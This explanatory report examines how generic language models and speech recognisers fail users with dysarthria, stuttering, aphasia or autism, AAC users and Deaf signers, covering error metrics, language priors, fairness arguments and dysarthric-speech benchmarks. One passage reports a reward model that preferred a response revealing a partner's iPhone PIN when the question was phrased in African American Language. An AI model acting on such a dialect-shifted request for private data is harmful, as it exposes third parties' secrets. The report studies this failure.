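# How generic language models serve disabled people whose speech or writing differs from the norm

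## Which users are affected, and how a language model handles speech and text

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots, voice assistants and writing aids use such models, often together with speech recognition, which converts speech to text automatically. Most of these products run on a generic model, which the developer trains on pooled data from many people and provides to everyone in the same version. The mix of speech and text in that pool, called the training distribution, determines what the model treats as likely. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026) point out in *Unheard in the Digital Age* that the pool for speech recognition is overwhelmingly fluent and standardised. People who speak or write differently because of a disability, or because their first language is a signed one, use the same products and often get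 worse results.

### The users

Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles. Florida Health Finder's *Dysarthria* lists stroke, multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease among its causes; cerebral palsy and the motor neurone disease ALS can also cause it. According to UMass Memorial Health's *What Is Dysarthria?*, the person knows which words to use but may be unable to make the right sounds. In an invented example, "set a timer for ten minutes" might come out as "seh a tie-uh fuh teh minih".

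People who stutter also know what they want to say. NIDCD, the US government's institute for deafness and communication disorders, describes stuttering as repeated sounds, syllables or words, prolonged sounds, and interruptions in speech known as blocks. The National Stuttering Association gives "D-d-d-dog" as an example of a repetition and "Mmmmmmilk" as an example of a prolongation. During a block, there is no sound. Some speakers swap in another word or add "you know" when they feel a stutter coming, so stuttering can affect their choice of words as well as the sound of their speech.

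Aphasia, unlike dysarthria, affects language itself. It is difficulty finding, forming or understanding words after brain damage, often from a stroke, and it usually extends to reading and writing. NIDCD's *Aphasia* gives "Walk dog" as an example of what a person with Broca's aphasia might say for "I will take the dog for a walk", and "book book two table" for two books on a table. Someone with Wernicke's aphasia may instead speak in long, fluent sentences that carry little meaning and contain made-up words ("smoodle pinkered"). A perfect transcript of dysarthric speech gives a language model the message, but "book book two table" still needs interpreting after it is transcribed, and with severe Wernicke's aphasia there may be no way to tell from the words what the person meant.

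Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the boards, apps and devices that people use alongside or instead of speech. ASHA's *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a guide from the American association of speech-language professionals, also counts gestures and manual signs, and cites an estimate that about 5 million Americans might benefit from AAC. An AAC user might type "late, van lift stuck" and have a synthetic voice read it out, but some users don't want the voice. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tobias Weinberg, an AAC user and researcher, usually types in large letters on a phone and shows people the screen.

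Many Deaf signers in the United States write English as a second language. American Sign Language (ASL) has its own grammar and vocabulary, and sign languages have no standard written form, as *Social App Accessibility for Deaf Signers* (2020) explains. Schneider and McCoy's *Recognizing Syntactic Errors in the Writing of Second Language Learners* corrects one signer's sentence, "Student always bothering me while I am at dorm", to "Students are always bothering me while I am at the dorm". ASL often has no separate sign for "be" and has no article system like English's, which probably explains the missing "are" and "the". Native Chinese speakers often drop "be" in English for a similar reason, so these errors reflect writing in a second language, not the writer's ability to think or communicate.

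Autistic writing is the hardest of these to characterise. One autistic participant in *TwIPS* (2024), a study of a texting app, reported adding tone tags to messages, which might look like "Great, another meeting /sarcastic". *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a common preference for direct and literal language, such as answering "Yes" to "Can you open the window?" as a question about ability, but notes that not every autistic person shares it. Research on the written style is thin. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that most of the literature concerns children and spoken language, and that its descriptions conflict, calling the language repetitive and clichéd but also idiosyncratic and full of newly coined words.

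These groups overlap. Aphasia can occur together with dysarthria, and AAC users include people with cerebral palsy, ALS, stroke and autism. *The Role of AAC in Social Communication and Community Engagement* (Frisch, Peters and Vertanen, 2025) reports an online discussion with five autistic adults. Four used speech, two used speech-generating apps, one had a communication book and one used ASL. Needs also change within one person. Some participants described shutdowns, periods of overload in which speaking becomes difficult or impossible, so a setting that suits someone in the morning may not suit them by the evening. An average score for "autistic users" or "AAC users" can therefore leave out most of what an individual would want to know.

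### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. After "I take my coffee with", the probability is high for "milk", lower for "cinnamon" and close to zero for "gravel". The model selects one word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, though the units are often pieces of words. Training compares such predictions with the actual next words in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those words more probable.

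Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. Chambers and Kelley explain it loosely as the model's degree of surprise at the next word. More exactly, for a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

If the model gave every word in a message a probability of one in ten, the perplexity of that message would be 10. Unusual phrasing generally raises perplexity. A correct, clear sentence can still have high perplexity if the model's training led it to assign low probabilities to the words.

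Prediction favours what was common in the training data, both when the system interprets an ambiguous sound or sentence and when it chooses words to write. This helps users whose speech or writing is close to the average, which is why autocomplete is useful.

Fine-tuning trains a working model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which shifts the model's probabilities. A developer could fine-tune a recogniser on recordings of many people with dysarthria, which would still give a pooled model, but with a more suitable pool. Weinberg and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model on messages that one person, Weinberg, had collected over seven months. Adjusting a model to an individual is called personalisation. Stored examples or written instructions can also personalise a model, without changing its internal numbers.

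### Two ways to take speech

*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a chained system as three separate parts. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a language model works on that text and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. A speech language model instead takes the audio directly, without a separate transcript. Some newer designs also take in and produce speech at the same time, with no fixed turns.

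In a chain, the language model usually receives only the transcript. If the recogniser writes "turn on the kitten light", the language model can probably work out from the other words that the user meant "kitchen". But if someone asks to call Dan and the recogniser writes "call Stan", nothing in the text suggests an error, because both are ordinary names, and the model doesn't have the audio that could have shown which one the user said. The system could still ask for confirmation, but it would need some reason to. If it goes ahead with the wrong call, the synthetic voice will announce it just as clearly as if the name were correct.

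A better language model doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of speech recognition errors. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) tested systems that transcribe spoken questions and pass the text to a language model to answer. Recognition errors caused a similar relative loss in performance across language models of different ability. In Korean, a single wrong character could be enough to change the question.

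Some errors occur before speech recognition begins. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić report that voice systems cut off many people who stutter before they finish a command. A system that treats silence as the end of a turn will do this whenever a block lasts long enough, and later stages cannot recover words that the microphone never recorded. A speech language model that relies on the same rule has the same problem.

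A speech language model ought to do better on the Dan and Stan problem, since it has the sound. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, put the question in terms of information. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to a task. The advantage available from listening directly is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I(A; Y) is the amount that the audio reveals about the answer, and I(T; Y) the amount that the transcript reveals. If the transcript already contains everything relevant, the difference is about zero, and the two designs should give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

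To test this, Billa compared each of three speech language models with a chain made up of the recogniser Whisper and the same language model that sits inside the speech model. Ultravox matched its chain most closely. When both were wrong in sorting news stories by topic, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. In another task, a question mentioned a "mountie", a Canadian police officer. Both systems mistook the word for "Amante", lost the clue and answered New York City instead of Toronto. Billa also found text resembling a transcript inside the speech models, and evidence that they depended on it. However, Qwen2-Audio agreed with its chain much less often than Ultravox did.

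The evidence on difficult audio is mixed. Billa found that when several people were talking in the background, the Whisper chains held up better than all the speech language models he tested. Jung and Choi found the reverse for noisy Korean questions. In the examples given in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the speech language model often recovered the general request when the chain's transcript was badly corrupted, but in one it replaced "rap" with "rock" where the chain got the word right. A wrong word like this may be worse for a disabled user than a badly corrupted transcript, because the response looks sensible and only the detail is wrong.

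None of this shows which design suits atypical speech. Billa's topic and reasoning tests used synthetic voices, and background noise is a poor substitute for dysarthria, which changes the familiar pattern of speech instead of covering it up.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser is word error rate (WER). A scorer lines up the system's output with a reference transcript and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N words in the reference,

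WER = (S + D + I) / N

A user says "please move my appointment with the dentist to Thursday morning", and the recogniser returns "move my appointment with the dentist to Tuesday early morning". It has deleted "please", substituted "Tuesday" for "Thursday" and inserted "early". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30%.

WER counts the three errors equally, though their consequences differ. Losing "please" does no harm, but the mistaken "Tuesday" sends the patient to the dentist on the wrong day. Teleki and colleagues also criticize WER for counting a harmless substitution the same as a slur or a threat. WER can exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words that nobody said. It also depends on the reference transcript, which for stuttered speech may keep the repetitions (a verbatim transcript) or leave them out (an intended transcript).

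*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) compares a word error rate (WER) below 5% on typical speech with 21.8% for one commercial recogniser, Deepgram Nova-3, on dysarthric speech.

### Misreading, misrepresenting and stereotyping

The dentist example is a misreading, because the system acted on something the user didn't say. Written input can also be misread, for instance if a chatbot takes a blunt but neutral message as an angry one. Misreading also includes hallucination, which is text that corresponds to nothing the speaker said. Teleki and colleagues cite studies in which speech recognisers hallucinated more often for people with aphasia and people who stutter. Hallucinated text can be hard to catch later in a chain because it may read well.

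Misrepresentation occurs in a system's output, when it writes on the user's behalf, as in a suggested reply or a rewritten email, and the words don't sound like that person or express what they meant. This can happen even when the system understands the request perfectly. Teleki and colleagues describe an "averaging effect", in which systems trained on data from many people flatten individual voices toward the most common patterns. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to rewrite sentences from Reddit, once as an autistic person and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) one. One model, Mistral NeMo, tended to return only the label "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version, while it produced coherent paraphrases for the neurotypical one. The models were fairly small, and an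 imagined autistic author is not a real user with a style of their own, so the study shows a weakness in the models but not how often it affects users.

Stereotyped advice is a separate problem. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six models to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?". When the user disclosed being autistic, the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. A model can give such advice even when it interprets the question correctly. The problem lies in the model's assumptions about autistic people, so better speech recognition or closer imitation of the user's style would not fix it.

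### Why a rejected suggestion is costly

Misrepresentation matters more because some users cannot easily delete a bad suggestion and type their own words. Weinberg and colleagues give a typical AAC composing speed of 12 to 18 words a minute, against 125 to 185 for ordinary speech. Even that AAC figure is fairly high, since Waller (2019), in *Telling tales*, gives the same range for composing with help such as word prediction. Selecting items directly yields 8 to 10 words a minute, and *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, a review of the technology, reports the same speed for eye-gaze systems. Scanning, where the user waits for the device to highlight the right item, yields about two.

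At these rates a twelve-word reply takes a speaker four to six seconds. An AAC user with word prediction needs 40 seconds to a minute, and someone who relies on scanning needs about six minutes. Waller notes that a pause becomes awkward after three seconds.

Suppose the device offers a twelve-word reply and four of the words are wrong. The user has to read it, find the errors, delete them and enter new words. At 12 to 18 words a minute, entering the four new words alone takes 13 to 20 seconds. If the user rejects the whole suggestion, the time spent reading it is added to the time needed to write the reply, which is a full minute at the slower speed. Accepting a nearly right sentence takes only a moment, so people may well accept sentences they would never have written. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions sound like them.

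## Arguments about why a generic model fails some users and what fair treatment would be

A developer can unintentionally leave some users far behind even as the product improves every year for most people. Training for a low average error, guessing that unclear words are common ones, and rewarding text that most people like may each explain part of this. The worked examples below illustrate each mechanism with invented numbers.

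### Training for a low average error

Training usually reduces a model's average error over the whole pool. If group g supplies a share p_g of the examples and has an error rate R_g, the average is

R = Σ p_g R_g

Suppose people with severe dysarthria supply 1% of the speech, and a recogniser gets 50% of their words wrong, against 5.0% for everyone else. The average error rate is 5.45%. Cutting the dysarthric speakers' rate from 50% to 20% lowers the average by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. Cutting everyone else's from 5.0% to 4.6% lowers it by 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.4 points. A team that judges its work by the average will choose the second improvement, which hardly anyone would notice, over the first, which might let dysarthric speakers use the product for the first time.

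In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this pattern representation disparity and show how it can grow. Users who get poor results may leave, and the developer then retrains on data from those who stayed. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, but random differences built up, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from one group.

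Hashimoto and colleagues sometimes assume that the fraction of users who leave each round equals their error rate. Each group's size then settles at its number of newcomers per round divided by its error rate. Suppose 100 people join each round, one of whom has severe dysarthria, and the error rate stays at 50% for people with severe dysarthria and 5% for everyone else. The groups settle at 2 and 1,980, so people with severe dysarthria make up about 0.1% of users, despite being 1% of newcomers. Real users may be slower to leave. Someone who can't type may put up with a bad recogniser for years, and the developer could mistake that for satisfaction.

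The averaging argument applies only when improving the model for the majority competes with improving it for the minority. A large enough model might serve both groups well, in which case training to improve average performance would eventually help the minority too. Competition for engineers' time and recording budgets is harder to avoid.

One remedy is to give extra weight in training to the examples with the highest error, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues tried this with autocomplete for tweets in African American and Standard American English. They had crowdworkers retype tweets using different versions of the system, then used 1,000 responses to simulate which users would stay. Median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue rose from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the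 majority. The workers were copying other people's tweets, so this is weak evidence about how dialect speakers would feel. With speech, a recording with a wrong transcript also produces high error, and giving it extra weight would teach the model the mistake.

### Guessing unclear words from common ones

A recogniser can combine two kinds of evidence: how well the audio fits a phrase, and how often people say that phrase. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, give the rule that early statistical recognisers used:

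P(words | audio) = P(audio | words) × P(words) / P(audio)

P(audio) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and compare the products of the other two terms. P(words) is called the language prior.

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant to "order more thickener", meaning the powder that some people with swallowing difficulties add to drinks. The speech recogniser produces two candidate words, "thickener" and "chicken".

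| | "thickener" | "chicken" |
|---|---|---|
| P(words) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Clear speaker: P(audio given words) | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Clear speaker: product | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Dysarthric speaker: P(audio given words) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Dysarthric speaker: product | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |

"Thickener" comes out ten times as likely as "chicken" for the clear speaker, but "chicken" comes out twenty times as likely for the dysarthric speaker, even though the audio still fits "thickener" five times better. The rule is sound, but P(words) describes the general public. If it described this user, who orders thickener as often as chicken, the same unclear audio would make "thickener" five times as likely as "chicken".

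The formula is exact for older recognisers, which combined an audio component with a separately trained language model. It is only an analogy for end-to-end recognisers, which learn to convert audio directly to text. These absorb a kind of language model from their training transcripts, but *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) explains that it shares parameters with the rest of the system. Researchers can approximate it by removing the audio's contribution, but computing it exactly is not feasible, according to *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021).

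The analogy is still useful. McDermott and colleagues took an end-to-end recogniser trained on YouTube videos, which got 17.5% of words wrong on voice searches. They divided out the word probabilities typical of YouTube and multiplied in those typical of voice searches. The error rate fell to 12.5% without retraining on new audio. The searches came from the general public, so how much disabled speakers would gain is unknown.

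A language model that corrects transcripts can change words the speech recogniser got right. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 130,000 pairs of faulty and correct transcripts, from recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. Given the correct transcript "cub bear teased his papa", it changed "teased" to "asked". The researchers suggest this may be because forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only seven times. In another transcript, "What Apple trained at", the model correctly changed "trained" to "trading" but wrongly changed "What" to "What's". A writing tool with the same tendency would rewrite the English of many Deaf signers.

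Correction had mixed results overall. On prompts that many participants had read, it cut WER from 15.64% to 4.69%, probably in part because the model had seen the same sentences in training. On TORGO, a separate set of recordings that includes speakers with cerebral palsy and ALS, it raised WER from 10.83% to 20.01%. Hernandez and colleagues then gave the model the recogniser's confidence in each word, so that it could leave the more certain words unchanged, and WER on TORGO fell to 10.58%.

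A language prior is useful if the system can set it aside when necessary. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that recognisers can identify the individual sounds of dysarthric speech correctly and still produce an incoherent sentence, which a language model might repair. But *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports fragments of German or Chinese in transcripts of severely distorted speech. It counts a transcript as a hallucination when the word error rate exceeds 100%, and found hallucination rates from 2.6% to 27.9% across models. The highest figure is misleading because it came mostly from a stock phrase that one model put before its transcripts. Checking candidate transcripts against the sound again before choosing one may help, and it reduced hallucinations in the four recognisers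 tested in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026).

### Rewarding text that most people like

Many chatbots go through preference training, in which people pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to pick conventional wording even when both responses are equally correct. Collecting more ratings won't remove that bias, because the new ratings will share it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after the initial stage makes a model's writing more predictable. But the loss of variety isn't inevitable. In the experiments reported in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*,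 some models wrote more varied text than the human examples they were meant to match, and fine-tuning could correct either too little or too much variety.

The closest evidence on non-standard English concerns dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, gave 17 reward models the same material in mainstream English and in African American Language. Every model predicted the preferred response less accurately in African American Language, by four percentage points on average. When asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer, but when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the response that gave out the PIN higher. Deaf signers' English often lacks "is" too, so the same test would be worth running on their writing.

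All 17 models also scored mainstream text higher than the African American version when software had produced that version, but only six did so on pairs written by people. Unnatural translations may therefore explain some of the apparent bias. They could also explain the lower accuracy, which Mire and colleagues measured only on translated text.

Writing suggestions also push people towards the majority's choices. Suppose 40% of people end their emails with "Thanks" and the rest use dozens of other endings. A tool that always offers the most likely ending will offer "Thanks" to everybody, and if everybody accepts it, the share using it rises from 40% to 100%. This is how the averaging effect described by Teleki and colleagues can arise. The name "averaging" is slightly misleading, because the text moves towards the most common choice, not a midpoint.

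*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote about food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote a message asking their boss for leave. Some had autocomplete from GPT-4o. With suggestions, the similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and Indian writers moved towards Americans' unassisted style more than Americans moved towards theirs. A program correctly identified the writer's country from the leave request 82.9% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar didn't explain the change.

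The Indian participants accepted more suggestions than the Americans and finished their tasks 35% faster than Indians writing without suggestions. They also had to modify suggestions in more of their tasks. People can evidently benefit from a tool while losing some of their own style. The experiment was about culture, and a shift from 0.48 to 0.54 is modest. But AAC users have a stronger reason to accept whatever appears because typing a replacement takes them far longer, which raises the question of whether the words are their own.

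### Three ideas of fairness

Equal error rates across groups are the easiest fairness standard to check, but a speech recogniser can meet it by getting half of everyone's words wrong. The result also depends on how the auditor defines the groups, because an acceptable average error rate for people with dysarthria can hide a rate that makes the recogniser useless for those with severe dysarthria.

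Hashimoto and colleagues take an alternative from the philosopher John Rawls, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Critics of Rawls object that this rule is extremely risk-averse, since any gain for the worst-off outweighs any loss to others. In the dysarthria example, a weaker assumption leads to the same answer. If each further reduction in errors matters less to a user than the last, going from 50% to 20% can easily be worth more in total than a tiny gain for everybody else.

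A second view is that diversity is a property of the data. Teleki and colleagues associate this view with technical research, where a developer collects speech from many accents, ages and languages and then checks whether the system works for each category. They contrast it with research on how people use technology, where researchers see diversity as a property of users' experience: who gets heard, on whose terms, and how that affects their identity and participation.

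A product can meet some of the three standards and fail another. For example, a speech recogniser could be trained on thousands of people who stutter, and have the same low error rate for them as for everyone else, but delete every repetition without notifying the user. It would meet the standards of diverse data and equal error rates, but a man who recorded an interview about his stutter would get a transcript that reads as if he spoke fluently.

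Users' experience is the standard closest to what they care about, but also the hardest to enforce. A regulator can compare error rates before a product goes on sale, whereas users' experiences differ and change over time, and people who have only ever had bad tools may be satisfied with very little. It seems sensible to keep a limit on error rates as a minimum requirement and to judge whether a product is good by what its users report.

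### Fluency as a condition of being heard

Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, who make the strongest moral case, argue that listeners often take fluency as a sign of competence and that schools and employers reward it. Developers then train voice systems on fluent speech and sell them to the same institutions for hiring, transcribing lectures and marking oral exams. When the software gets a student's answer wrong, people tend to blame the student's voice. Users learn to slow down, swap words or rehearse what they will say, and this constant "masking" is tiring.

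They conclude that recognising diverse speech is a matter of equity and should not be treated as an accommodation. They want outside audits, accessibility policies that explicitly mention speech, and datasets made together with the people recorded. For hiring, their recommendations include anonymous applications and structured interviews, with longer pauses or written answers for those who need them. Written answers are ordinarily considered an accommodation, so their distinction makes most sense if equity means offering such options from the start, without anyone having to ask.

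The article only reviews existing research, and some of its evidence comes from groups other than people who stutter. It cites a study of 108 people in which frequent voice assistant errors lowered the self-esteem of Black participants but not of white ones. The study shows that errors can do more than waste time, but not that they affect people who stutter in the same way. The article also predicts that the gains from training on dysarthric speech will carry over to stuttering, which is plausible but would need testing.

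### The agenda of Teleki and colleagues

In a September 2026 position paper, Teleki and colleagues blame a split between researchers who build speech systems and those who study their use. They identify three problems, using AAC as their main example.

The first is an incomplete model of communication. Most systems handle only words, but conversation also depends on timing, gesture, humour and small signals of attention. If an AAC user's joke arrives ten seconds late, for example, it may no longer be funny. The paper proposes expressive synthetic voices, trained on data that the user contributes and controls. Researchers would evaluate a voice by asking users what they meant to convey, asking their conversation partners what came across, and comparing the answers.

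The second is an incomplete model of identity. Systems assign people to fixed categories and treat variation as a defect, but a person's speech changes with age, with company and as a condition progresses. AAC users often have to choose the "least wrong" voice available. Some disabled people want a voice that sounds disabled, while others prefer one that strangers will understand more easily. Teleki and colleagues propose both tools for refining a voice over time and community-led development, such as the speech recognition Te Hiku Media builds for and with Māori speakers.

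The third problem is metrics that measure the wrong thing. Once a field competes on one metric, developers improve that metric whether or not the product gets better for anyone. The paper recommends pairing each overall score with an evaluation that affected users help to define, including detailed studies of people whose needs fit no category. The user, people who know the user, and strangers would each judge a synthetic voice.

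The paper calls its proposals sketches and warns that lessons from AAC won't transfer neatly to everyone else. Sensors that read a user's face or body could be used for surveillance, personalisation raises questions about who owns a cloned voice, and small companies may not be able to afford elaborate evaluations. The paper also acknowledges that the division between two research communities is oversimplified.

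Their criticism of metrics is the best supported of the three, because the flaws of WER are easy to demonstrate. Their claim that poor metrics are the field's main failure is harder to assess, since WER describes the problem well enough for someone whose recogniser gets every second word wrong.

### Would more data or stronger models be enough?

Whether more data helps depends on whose speech is added and how it is transcribed. If a developer makes the pool ten times larger with the same mix, the model has ten times as many dysarthric recordings, which should help. But their share is still 1%, so the incentive to improve the majority's results first is unchanged. Raising the share would change that incentive, but only for people who resemble those recorded. The correction model of Hernandez and colleagues had plenty of data from people with Parkinson's disease and still nearly doubled the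 errors on TORGO. More recordings also don't help if the transcripts follow the wrong convention. A million stuttered recordings transcribed without the repetitions will teach a model to remove repetitions.

The case for waiting for stronger general models has some merit. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) points out that if a model's error were small enough for every individual, no disparity would remain between groups, however they were defined. Stronger models should also make better use of context, such as repeated purchases of thickener in a user's shopping history.

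The evidence so far is discouraging for severe dysarthria. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* reports a word error rate of about 1 to 2% for the leading systems on mild dysarthria, but above 51% for every system on severe dysarthria. General-purpose models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families did no better on severe dysarthria than conventional recognisers. Newer models have since replaced these general-purpose models, so the results could be out of date.

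A more capable model may still fail some users for two reasons. First, if a speaker's "thickener" and "chicken" sound identical, the model cannot tell them apart from the audio, so it needs to know something about the speaker or ask which word they meant. Second, a low error rate is only useful if it counts what the user considers an error. A model that perfectly matches transcripts with the repetitions removed still fails a user who wanted every repetition kept.

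### When correction is unwelcome

Users often want a system to correct for differences in their speech or writing. A person with dysarthria who asks for the lights to go on wants the system to work out the intended words, and has no reason to care whether it records the consonants faithfully. Conflict arises when the system's corrections change how the user appears to other people.

Users disagree about whether transcripts should keep disfluencies. Teleki and colleagues cite research in which people who stutter wanted control over this, because a fluent version can erase part of who they are. In another study they cite, people with aphasia preferred the cleanest version. The choice of transcript can also change which recogniser ranks best. No single default will satisfy both groups, and one person may want a clean email but a verbatim interview. A visible setting would resolve much of this,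 provided that AAC users can change it without much typing.

### Claims that evidence could settle

Researchers cannot use a benchmark to decide how to weigh a large gain for a few people against a small gain for many, because that is a moral question. Most of the other disagreements are at least partly empirical.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Training on the average causes the gap | Retrain one model on the same data with more weight on high-error speakers, and compare results by severity |
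| The language prior replaces rare phrases with common ones | Have dysarthric speakers record similar-sounding rare and common phrases, and count the errors in each direction |
| Preference training flattens disabled users' style | Have a model continue users' own messages before and after preference training, and ask the users, without telling them which is which, what sounds like them |
| Stronger general models will close the gap | Run successive models on the same new recordings, and track the gap at each level of severity |
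| Lower WER means a better experience | Vary the error rate during real tasks, and ask users whether they notice and what it costs them |

Outsiders would struggle to run the preference-training test on most commercial chatbots, because they would need the model from before preference training, and many companies don't release even the finished model's weights. The test of rare and common phrases needs only a few willing speakers and an ordinary speech recogniser.

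## Benchmarks of transcription for dysarthric and aphasic speech

Most published tests of speech recognition for disabled people measure how many words a system gets wrong on a fixed set of recordings. The results depend heavily on who was recorded and what they were asked to say.

### The recordings

TORGO contains speech from eight people with dysarthria, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS, and from seven speakers without dysarthria for comparison. The recordings are of single words, sentences and longer passages in North American English, mostly read aloud. TORGO labels the dysarthria as mild in two of the eight, moderate in two and severe in four. Ali Alsayegh and Tariq Masood's *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, which uses TORGO, notes that these labels don't come from a standard clinical assessment. "Severe"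 therefore means severe compared with the other people in TORGO.

UA-Speech, another common test set, consists entirely of single words. It suits tests of short commands but is a poor guide to how well someone could dictate a message, because the recogniser has no neighbouring words to use as context.

The Speech Accessibility Project is much larger, with 959 speakers who have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or the effects of a stroke. They give commands to a digital assistant, read sentences and answer open questions. For about 3% of the recordings, a clinician rated qualities such as imprecise consonants, breathiness and slow speech from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). Only one clinician rated each recording, so researchers can't check whether clinicians agree on the ratings. Researchers have to apply for access through their institutions, and Alsayegh and Masood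 chose TORGO partly because approval would have taken too long.

Reading aloud removes much of what makes everyday speech hard to recognise. The speaker doesn't have to find the words, and nobody is waiting impatiently for them to finish. A system with a low error rate on read sentences may therefore make more errors in conversation.

### Eight commercial systems in September 2025

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial systems on 732 TORGO recordings of at least three words each. Four were conventional recognisers, and four were general-purpose models that accept audio. All ran on default settings with no training on the speakers. The table shows the average WER in percent.

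| System | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1 | 23.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

GPT-4o did best on mild dysarthria, but on severe dysarthria two conventional recognisers beat it by at least seven points. A large language model's knowledge of likely sentences evidently didn't make up for the unclear sound. Alsayegh and Masood capped the error rate for each recording at 100%. The averages would be worse without the cap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, produced about 4,000 words for one eight-word sentence.

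The results for severe dysarthria were closer to all or nothing than the average error rate of 60% might suggest. Across the eight systems, 9.9% of the transcripts were perfect, while 27.8% had an error rate of 100% or more. Users might find this easier to live with than a steady 60%, provided the system could detect when it had failed and ask them to repeat the sentence.

Error rates also vary widely among people with the same severity label. Two of the speakers labelled severe had average error rates of 49.3% and 77.5% across the systems, though the speakers didn't all read the same sentences, which may explain part of the gap. Each "moderate" figure in the table comes from only two people. AssemblyAI got 10.5% of one speaker's words wrong and 27.5% of the other's, so its average of 18.2% isn't close to either speaker's rate.

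Some of the errors would be hard for a reader to notice. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost", which is grammatical and sounds plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often added words, mainly for the speaker whom most systems transcribed least accurately.

Alsayegh and Masood also checked whether WER made the transcripts look worse than they were, using BERTScore, which estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. Of 1,857 transcripts with an error rate of at least 50%, only 23 scored 70 or more on a scale where a perfect match scores 100. WER has real flaws, but here it was a fair guide to whether badly garbled sentences kept their meaning. BERTScore has had little testing on dysarthric speech, so this check isn't conclusive.

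Slow transcription would be a problem in conversation even if the transcripts were perfect. GPT-4o Mini took about 1.6 seconds per recording and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13. Alsayegh and Masood put the typical gap before a reply in conversation at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and none of the eight systems was that fast.

All these figures date from 17 and 18 September 2025, and providers can change a service without telling customers, so the table is no guide to which product to buy today.

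### Why the same instruction helped one family of models and not the other

The general-purpose models accept written instructions along with the audio, and Alsayegh and Masood tried three versions. In the longest, they explained that the speech was dysarthric and might be slurred, slow or imprecise, asked for a word-for-word English transcript, and told the model not to guess at unclear words. In the second, they left out the sentence about guessing. In the shortest, they asked only for a word-for-word English transcript.

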